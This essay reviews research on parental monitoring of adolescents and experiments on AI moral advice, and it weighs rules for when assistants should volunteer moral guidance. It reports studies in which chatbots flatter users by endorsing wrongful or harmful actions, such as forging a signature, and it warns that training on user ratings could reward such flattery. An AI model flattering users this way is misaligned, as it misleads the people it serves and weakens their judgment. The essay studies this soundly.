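In a follow-up with 271 parent-adolescent pairs, about half agreed on how often the parent tracked the adolescent. When they disagreed, the adolescent often thought tracking was more frequent than the parent said. In 3% to 12% of pairs, depending on what was tracked, the adolescent believed the parent was tracking it but the parent reported not doing so. These adolescents resemble the boy whose mother never opens the app, although Boele and colleagues didn't test whether the belief changed the adolescents' behavior.

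Tracking also gives parents different information than conversation does. A school portal can show a father that his daughter failed a test, but he still depends on her to tell him that she had been up all night after a quarrel with her best friend.

### More of it, please, or less

Some adolescents want their parents to monitor them more. In *Do Parents Meet Adolescents' Monitoring Standards* (Cottrell, Rishel and colleagues, 2015), 519 adolescents in West Virginia compared their parents with a "good parent" in nine areas of life. In every area, most said that their parents monitored them about as much as they should. The rest said their parents monitored them too much or too little, in proportions that depended heavily on the area.

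| Area | Wanted more monitoring | Wanted less monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 25.8% | 8.5% |
| Schoolwork | 24.2% | 12.3% |
| Money | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Mood | 15.3% | 19.8% |
| Plans with friends | 12.6% | 22.8% |
| Telephone use | 5.5% | 23.8% |

Students in Li and colleagues' survey similarly welcomed an AI tutor's help with a hard problem but not its reminders to concentrate. In both surveys, young people were more open to attention when it could help them with a task or a need than when it focused on how they spent their time. Neither survey directly covered moral advice, though choosing friends is closer to a moral question than algebra is.

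In a survey, adolescents who thought their parents should monitor them more told their parents the least and reported the most risky behavior. Those who wanted less monitoring also reported more risky behavior than those who were satisfied. We can't tell from the survey whether more monitoring would have helped the adolescents who wanted it. A company that set the frequency of an assistant's advice by asking users what they wanted should expect their answers to differ, but the users who wanted more advice might already be in trouble.

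Adolescents object more in some areas than in others, and Tilton-Weaver and Marshall attribute much of this difference to whether adolescents consider a matter personal. In an experiment they describe, American adolescents read about imaginary parents who exercised moderate or high control. The adolescents saw highly controlling parents as intrusive and took the control as a sign that the child mattered less to them. They reacted worst to high control over personal matters. Because the researchers chose how controlling the imaginary parents were, the adolescents' own behavior can't explain the difference, though it could in a survey of real families. However, the adolescents were judging parents in a story, and they might react differently to the parents they live with.

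### Following families for years

Longer studies give little support to the idea that more monitoring leads to better behavior. Kerr (2005), in *Bortom föräldraskap*, reports on a project that followed adolescents aged 10 to 18 and their parents in a Swedish municipality for five years. More monitoring did not predict less delinquency later, but parents' angry outbursts and emotional coldness predicted more.

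The project also showed how strongly children affect their parents. When adolescents behaved badly at home, their parents tended to monitor them less and withdraw emotionally. Parents also said they would try to stop their child from drinking, but when the child did drink, they tended to decide that drinking was less of a problem than they had thought.

Several studies suggest that intrusive monitoring can backfire. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe Swedish research that linked restrictive monitoring to a growing feeling of being overcontrolled, and linked that feeling to more rule-breaking, more symptoms of depression and lower self-esteem. Ordinary rules predicted less rule-breaking but also lower self-esteem. According to *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing*, parents' rules helped prevent criminal behavior, but their questions did not and could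 make matters worse, especially for adventurous adolescents and those who got on badly with their parents.

Intrusion may also lead children to hide the information their parents want. *Social Media Use and Monitoring for Adolescents With Depression* (Biernesser, Montano and colleagues, 2020) summarizes earlier research linking covert searches for a child's private information to greater secrecy. In the paper's own interviews with 23 parents of adolescents who had depression, some parents said they kept their child's passwords, and some asked siblings or friends what the child was doing online. The paper also cites a meta-analysis that linked parents openly discussing media use with their children, or using media with them, to less risky behavior on social media. The meta-analysis found no such link for restrictions alone.

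But parents' questions don't always fail. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall cite an American study in which mothers' questions predicted a fall in delinquency among young adolescents who spent a lot of time unsupervised, and among those who doubted their parents' right to make rules. The second finding is surprising, since those adolescents might be expected to resist questions most. Perhaps adolescents who accept their parents' rules behave much the same whether or not their parents ask, so questions can affect only the others.

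The closest evidence on unwelcome moral advice comes from another Swedish study that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe, which examined what happened when parents told adolescents that they disapproved of their friends. In mid-adolescence, disapproval made a friendship with a delinquent peer more likely. Among older adolescents, disapproval was associated with less influence from delinquent friends for those who were already fairly delinquent, but with more influence for those who were better behaved. The same guidance can apparently help one person and harm another who is a few years younger or has a different history. The younger adolescents' response fits the theory of reactance, although the study didn't measure whether they felt their freedom was threatened.

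### Why cause is so hard to establish

Suppose monitoring prevents one incident a year for any child. Without it, a cautious girl would get into trouble once a year and a reckless boy five times. If only the boy's parents monitor, he gets into trouble four times and she does once, so monitoring looks harmful. If the boy's parents have given up and only the girl's parents monitor, she has no incidents and he has five, so monitoring seems to prevent five incidents a year instead of one.

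Alarm can make parents ask more questions, and Kerr's results suggest that exhaustion or resignation can make them ask fewer. The error could therefore be in either direction, and researchers can't correct for it by assuming that parents monitor troubled children more.

Surveying the same families repeatedly helps separate cause from effect, since an effect can't come before its cause. In *A Longitudinal Examination of the Bidirectional Associations Among Perceived Parenting Behaviors* (2011), which followed 2,941 adolescents through four years of high school, parents' knowledge and adolescents' problem behavior each predicted the other. But the order in which surveys record events can mislead. A father may start asking questions in March because he smells smoke on his son's clothes, and the son may first admit to smoking in a survey in June. The questions would then appear to come before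 the smoking, even though the smoking prompted them.

A better method is to compare each family with itself at different times, which removes lasting differences between families, such as a child's temperament or the neighborhood. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* reports that when adolescents told their parents more than usual, their delinquency later fell, and when their delinquency fell, they later told their parents more. An earlier study by Keijsers used the same kind of comparison and found no link in either direction. This method can't rule out changes that affect both delinquency and how much adolescents tell their parents. For example, a boy who joins a new group of friends may start stealing and stop talking to his parents in the same month.

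*How Do Adolescents Manage Information in the Relationship with Their Parents* explains that adolescents tend to hide more from their parents over time, probably in part because they want privacy and independence. If a study finds that children are more secretive two years after their parents began checking their phones, researchers therefore need to know how much of that increase would have happened anyway.

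### From parents to assistants

The finding most likely to apply to assistants is that an advisor's knowledge depends on what people are willing to tell it. An assistant with access to a man's bank account could see that he bought six bottles of wine, but not that they were for his sister's wedding. If it commented on his drinking whenever he mentioned a glass of wine, he might stop mentioning it. The assistant would then give worse advice on other matters, such as whether a new medicine is safe for him. No study of monitoring has tested whether unsolicited moral advice from an assistant has this effect, and an experiment on a single recommendation would not detect it.

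Parents can also punish, which an assistant ordinarily can't do. If monitoring works largely through children's fear of getting caught, an assistant that watched just as closely would have less influence. Its users would also have less reason to hide things, and some people already find it easier to discuss an embarrassing problem with a phone than with a relative. But adolescents withhold information for other reasons too, such as thinking it is nobody else's business, and adults presumably think that about more of their lives.

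That belief makes authority important. Most adolescents grant their parents some right to ask about school, and society expects parents to keep their children safe. An assistant has no such authority unless its user gives it some, such as by asking for help drinking less. Permission to comment on drinking wouldn't obviously extend to the user's marriage. But an adult can silence or replace an assistant, which a 14-year-old can't do with a mother, so adults may tolerate remarks from an assistant that would feel like control from a parent. They may also just turn it off.

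Affection is harder to compare between parents and assistants. A parent's coldness can hurt because a child needs the parent's love, and some children may welcome questions as a sign of interest. An assistant's disapproval probably hurts less, although participants in Akbulut and colleagues' trial felt closer to a chatbot after five days. If users become attached to an assistant, they might start to care about its disapproval and hide things from it, as they would from a parent.

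Age is the main limit on the comparison. The effects of parents' disapproval seem to differ between younger and older adolescents, so they are weak evidence of how a 40-year-old would respond. The research applies more directly to adolescents who use assistants. If an assistant reported to their parents, they would again face the threat of punishment and have a reason to tell the assistant as little as possible.

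## Should assistants limit unrequested guidance about values and conduct?

If adults regard most of how they live as their own business, an assistant has a reason not to comment on it unless asked. But most people would want a friend to speak up before they did something they would later be ashamed of. The choice matters because experiments show that people don't ignore moral advice from machines.

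### How far moral advice moves people

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each American participant one of these answers and asked them to judge one of two dilemmas. In the first, a person can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path.

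In both dilemmas, people's judgments leaned towards the advice they had read, and in the bridge dilemma the advice determined which side the majority took. The effect was almost the same whether people thought the advice came from ChatGPT or from a "moral advisor". Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Yet the judgments they said they would have made also leaned towards the advice they had read, so they evidently underestimated its influence.

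The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analyzed only the 767 who could later identify both the advisor and the advice. People who pay that much attention may be easier to sway. No participants judged the dilemmas without advice, so the experiment can compare the effects of opposite recommendations but can't show how far each one moved people from their own view.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used dilemmas more ordinary than the trolley problem. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people in the United Kingdom marked their answers on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read generous advice. Participants trusted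 a philosopher with a PhD more than ChatGPT, but followed advice from both about equally.

In the second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot about other problems. One version gave useful answers, while the other gave absurd ones, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about a moral dilemma. People trusted the absurd chatbot much less, but its advice influenced them just as much.

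The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for selfish advice. Advice with no reasons, lengthened with a summary of the dilemma, moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. The published averages imply that advice with ordinary reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Ridiculous reasons, such as a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels, moved people about 7 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backlash and advise caution about it. They conclude that people check whether moral advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

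*Justification optional* describes an experiment with 1,269 people who likewise accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them. This was true whether they thought the advice came from a chatbot or from a human moral advisor. One possible explanation is that any recommendation offers an easy way out of a dilemma.

If so, a passing remark such as "I'd sell it to your uncle" could influence people nearly as much as a careful argument. But all of these experiments used imaginary dilemmas and a single session, and people may be harder to sway when a real decision involves their own family.

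### Reasons to hold back

Philosophers have long been uneasy about moral deference, or adopting a moral belief just because someone else holds it. Landes and colleagues give the example of someone who decides that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. Such a person may be right without understanding why, and gets no practice in working out moral questions. A user who asks for moral advice has at least chosen to consult someone, whereas an assistant that gives it unasked makes that choice for the user.

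This objection counts more against verdicts than against reminders. A reminder such as "You promised it to your uncle" gives the user a fact to reason with, perhaps one they had forgotten. It also hints at a verdict, because there would be little point in mentioning the promise otherwise.

A second worry is that many people may get the same advice. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different friend about the same moral question, and each friend moves them 10 points in a random direction. Most of these shifts would cancel out, and average opinion would typically move by about 0.3 points. If one assistant moved all 1,000 people 10 points in the same direction, average opinion would move by 10 points. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* makes a similar argument about ChatGPT, which receives around a billion messages a day. The contradictory answers that Krügel and colleagues criticized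 would have done less harm in this respect than consistent ones.

Withholding moral guidance also favors some values over others. An article in Lawfare criticizes the constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude as reflecting the ethics of Western, educated and rich societies, partly because it emphasizes privacy and individual autonomy. A rule against moral remarks would rest on much the same values. In a family or religious community where people expect to correct one another, an assistant that never did so would promote a particular view of how to live. A limit on unrequested guidance also wouldn't affect requested advice, which can spread one company's values just as widely.

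Fatigue is a more practical concern. Users may mute an assistant that comments on their swearing, wasted food and late replies before it can warn them against lying on a visa application. But the research on hospital alerts favored choosing warnings better over simply sending fewer, so fatigue is a reason to leave out the remark about swearing, but not the warning about the visa.

Moral remarks may also annoy people, depending partly on the wording. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people imagined planning to do something unwise or wasteful, such as ordering a large pizza against dietary advice or watering plants with a hosepipe. A chatbot then corrected them bluntly ("You should not use a hosepipe"), politely, or with a pretended slip of the tongue that revealed disapproval.

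Blunt corrections caused the most reactance and did the least to change people's intentions. Polite ones were the most persuasive, but people found them dull. Pretended slips were livelier and fell between the two in persuasiveness, but they are deceptive, which would make them an odd way to give advice about honesty. Politeness can therefore reduce annoyance, though users who are bored by polite remarks in one session may no longer read them after a month.

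### What silence can cost

People can't ask about a mistake they haven't noticed. A man who wants help wording a message to his sister may not realize that it betrays a friend's confidence. If the assistant only improves his wording, he gets what he asked for but may regret sending the message. Much unrequested guidance would probably come up like this, in a conversation the user started about something else.

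*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that chatbots too rarely challenge users' conduct. The researchers compared the answers of 11 AI models with human judgments and found that the models endorsed users' actions or plans 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster behaved badly in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, which included adding a former supervisor's signature to a piece of work.

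These rates may be out of date because one of the models was GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of such approval in three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most others would think them wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. The table compares people who received approval with those who received disapproval.

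| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest for real disputes, where people knew the history and had probably already made up their minds, but approval still raised their belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale. Neither a warmer tone nor the label changed the effect on people's judgments. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

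People nevertheless rated the approving replies as better and were about 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. A company that trained its assistant on user ratings could therefore teach it not to mention the faults that users most need to hear about.

The experiments had no group that received a neutral reply, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left this group out because people often took "neutral" answers as approval. This tendency is the best evidence that an assistant's silence can mislead. But the participants were discussing whether they had behaved well, so an answer that avoided the question could easily look like a yes. Someone who asks for help with spelling may read nothing into a reply that covers only spelling. The results therefore support answering honestly when asked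 more strongly than they support volunteering opinions.

Cheng told Stanford (2026) that AI advice doesn't give people "tough love" by default, and that people may lose the skills they need in difficult social situations. A chatbot that constantly criticized its users might also weaken those skills, because users would no longer need to notice their own faults.

Limits could also take help away from the people who use it best. In the experiment that withheld some financial advice, people who didn't consider themselves experts showed no clear sign of tiring of constant advice, so withholding it only deprived them of useful suggestions. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two studies with 1,925 people that those who were more afraid of being wrong were also more influenced by advice, whether from ChatGPT or from an expert. Limits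 would therefore affect these people most, harming them if the advice is good and helping them if it is bad.

Scientific American quotes researchers who look forward to high-quality ethical advice being available to everyone "at any moment", and suggests that this could help with subjects, such as sex, that people find hard to discuss. A limit on unrequested guidance would still let people ask about these subjects. It would affect only people who don't know they have something to ask about, or who never get round to asking.

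### Rationing may not reduce influence

An assistant that speaks less can have just as much influence, or more, though both sides tend to assume it has less. Suppose an assistant makes 20 moral remarks a month and its user acts on two of them (10%). If the assistant cuts back to five remarks and the user still acts on two (40%), its influence is unchanged. If the user acts on three (60%), its influence has grown by half. The remaining remarks would probably also concern more serious matters, so the assistant could change fewer decisions and still have a greater effect on the user's life.

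Acceptance is unlikely to increase fourfold. In the experiments that withheld advice at random, total influence fell for most people and held steady only for those who rated themselves financial experts. Rationing advice may therefore reduce its influence on most users, with the main exception being confident users, who are the most likely to complain about too much advice.

An assistant's silence can also influence people. Suppose 20 of a woman's next 100 moral decisions would be mistakes by her own standards. Her assistant comments on 16 of these mistakes and, wrongly, on four of the sound decisions. It stays silent about the other 80 decisions, four of which are mistakes. When it says nothing, the chance that she is making a mistake is therefore 5%, compared with 20% overall, so she would be right to find the silence reassuring.

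If an assistant never made moral remarks, users could infer nothing from its silence. The better an assistant is at choosing when to make such remarks, the more its silence amounts to approval, even when it has missed a problem. Users of an assistant that never makes them may also feel reassured, but they have no good reason to, and the company could tell them so.

A company that wants its assistant to have less moral influence might do better to change the content of the advice. Krügel and colleagues suggest that chatbots should decline to take moral stances and ideally give arguments on both sides. They concede that a chatbot may fail to recognize everyday dilemmas because they are subtle. Landes and colleagues' results offer some support for leaving out the recommendation, since a recommendation alone influenced people about as much as one with reasons. But every participant received a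 recommendation, so it's unclear how much reasons alone would influence people.

### Five possible rules

A woman who tells her assistant about three plans in one week can illustrate how different rules would work. On Monday she decides to skip her run. On Wednesday she asks for help with an online advertisement for the laptop she has promised to her uncle. On Friday she asks the assistant to tidy up a job application that lists a degree she never finished, as she mentioned in an earlier conversation.

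An assistant that spoke only when asked would say nothing about any of these. This rule is easy to understand and gives her the most control. The rule works poorly for the degree, because she may not have thought about what happens when an employer checks it. The company would also have to decide what counts as asking, since "Does this look all right?" could be about layout or honesty.

An assistant that asks permission before giving guidance still reveals much of it. If it asks a user whether she would like a comment on her application, she will guess that something is wrong with it. In Harari and Amir's study, workers found an offer of help about as threatening as help already given. Permission may work better if she gives it once for a whole subject, perhaps by telling the assistant to speak up whenever she is about to break a promise.

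An assistant with a fixed quota of one remark a week might use it up on Monday's run and have nothing left for Friday's application, or save it for something serious and reach Sunday without using it. A quota limits annoyance, and outsiders could easily check whether a company was keeping to it. But people need advice more in some weeks than in others, as the medical interns did. A quota also makes silence misleading, since the user can't tell whether the assistant has no objection or has used up its remarks.

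If the assistant offered unrequested guidance only when the stakes were high, it would comment on the degree but not the run. The laptop is a harder case. The sum is small, but the uncle may have been counting on it, and she may care more about keeping her word than about $100. Applying the threshold requires someone to judge how serious a broken promise is, and if the company makes that judgment for everyone, one system's values would again be guiding many people.

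User-set limits let people decide which unrequested guidance they receive. A user could ask for remarks about promises but none about exercise, much as people in the experiment on phone use set limits for their own apps. But few people look for such settings, so most would get the company's default. Someone who is becoming dishonest may also be especially likely to turn off remarks about honesty.

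The last two rules complement each other. Users could choose the subjects on which they want an assistant to speak freely, and the assistant could apply a high threshold to everything else.

### Working out a threshold

Such a threshold compares what a remark might achieve with what it costs. The assistant speaks if:

chance of error × benefit of correcting it > interruption cost + lost receptivity

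An unrequested remark takes the user's time and can irritate them. It can also make them pay less attention later, a harm called lost receptivity. For example, if a remark makes the user 0.4 percentage points less likely to heed a future warning worth 100 units, the lost receptivity is 0.4 units.

Suppose that correcting a mistake does 10 units of good, while the interruption does 0.3 units of harm and the lost receptivity does 0.4, or 0.7 in total. If there is a 5% chance that the user is mistaken, the expected benefit is 0.5 and the assistant should stay silent. At a 20% chance, the expected benefit is 2 and it should speak. The break-even point is 7%. It would be 0.7% if the correction did 100 units of good, and 70% if it did 1, so an assistant that followed the rule would mention a possible catastrophe on slight evidence and a minor lapse only when it was fairly sure.

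The expected benefit of advice shrinks if the user may ignore it, as with the program that advised simulated doctors. If she follows only 30% of correct warnings, the assistant should stay silent even when the chance of error is 20%.

The formula also counts a mistaken warning only as an interruption, but people often defer to moral advice without examining it. If there is a 20% chance that the user is making an error, four out of five warnings would be mistaken. Suppose she always does what the assistant suggests, and loses 2 when she abandons a sound decision. The expected gain from speaking is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.7 lost by interrupting her. The break-even chance of error rises from 7% to 22.5%, so an assistant needs to be surer before it speaks when people defer more readily.

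No one can estimate all of these numbers. The user knows best how much a mistake would matter to her, and could say so in advance. The assistant has to estimate the chance of error in the moment, often without knowing all the facts. For example, the uncle may already have bought another laptop. For a moral decision, the assistant also needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. It could use the user's own standard and judge whether she would consider the decision a mistake if she thought about it. That would avoid imposing the company's values, but it would also mean saying nothing to a user who is content to cheat.

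The company is best placed to estimate the harms of unrequested remarks. It can count how often people dismiss or mute them, which gives a rough idea of how disruptive they are. It is much harder to measure whether the remarks make people less receptive, because that effect appears later. The company would have to randomly vary the number of remarks and then see how people respond to an important warning weeks or months afterwards. Important warnings are rare, so such a trial would need a great many users.

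The company also has its own interests. If it measured the harm done by criticism through user ratings, it would probably overestimate that harm, since Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the chatbot that flattered them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimizing for benefit to users rather than for revenue or time spent on its products. Outsiders would need to see its estimates of that harm to judge whether it applies this principle to unwelcome remarks.

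### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for their models that discourage moralizing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells its models not to moralize to users who haven't asked for it and not to steer them towards the model's own goals. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's summary of an earlier edition, pairs the rule against steering with an instruction to give critical feedback where appropriate. If a request seems to conflict with the user's broader aims, the model should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision.

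Under these rules, a model could warn the woman that she might lose the job over the false degree, because she presumably wants to keep the job. It would have less reason to tell her that she owes the laptop to her uncle.

OpenAI has revised the document since that edition. Its release notes list changes in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, and none to the rules on moralizing. OpenAI wants its models to intervene more with teenagers. When there are credible signs of risk, the models should step in early and encourage the young person to involve a parent or another trusted adult. In effect, the stakes needed to justify intervening are lower for younger users.

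Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists lecturing people who haven't asked among the faults of an overcautious assistant. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, but also to volunteer relevant information by default and to say when a plan seems mistaken before accepting the user's choice. It also calls for restraint because Claude, unlike a human advisor, talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society as a whole.

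Both companies thus allow a model to point out a practical problem more readily than to pass moral judgment. Their rules mostly concern what a model should do in a given conversation, so an assistant could follow them in every conversation and still make more remarks over a month than its user wanted. Models also do not always behave as their developers intend. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the *Model Spec*.

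Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, a research note from April 2026, argues for somewhat more unrequested guidance. The author wrote imaginary requests for advice and compared the answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with those an ideal advisor might give. The chatbots raised ethical considerations less often than the author wanted. The note's draft rules allow an assistant to raise a consideration the user has missed if it does so openly. Whether it should do so depends on the stakes and on how receptive the user is likely to be, and it should hold back if the user would probably find the remark preachy. The author spent only a couple of days on the exercise and calls the conclusions very tentative.

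In one example, a senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritize. The senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state. The ideal assistant answers the question, then says it will "flag separately" a pandemic preparedness bill that does poorly on both counts but could matter enormously. In another example, an executive at an AI company dismisses the safety team's concerns and asks how to justify giving the team few resources. The assistant says it disagrees, then helps with the wording.

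Stating a disagreement once and then helping should limit annoyance, and the aide can discount the remark because it was made openly. But this openness may not reduce the assistant's influence by much. Krügel and colleagues' participants knew who had advised them and were swayed anyway, and Landes and colleagues' participants followed recommendations that came with no reasons. If aides in many Senate offices consulted the same assistant, they might all read the same remark about the same bill. That would be welcome if the bill deserved the attention, but the assistant's developer would have influenced the Senate's priorities without any of the aides asking for it.
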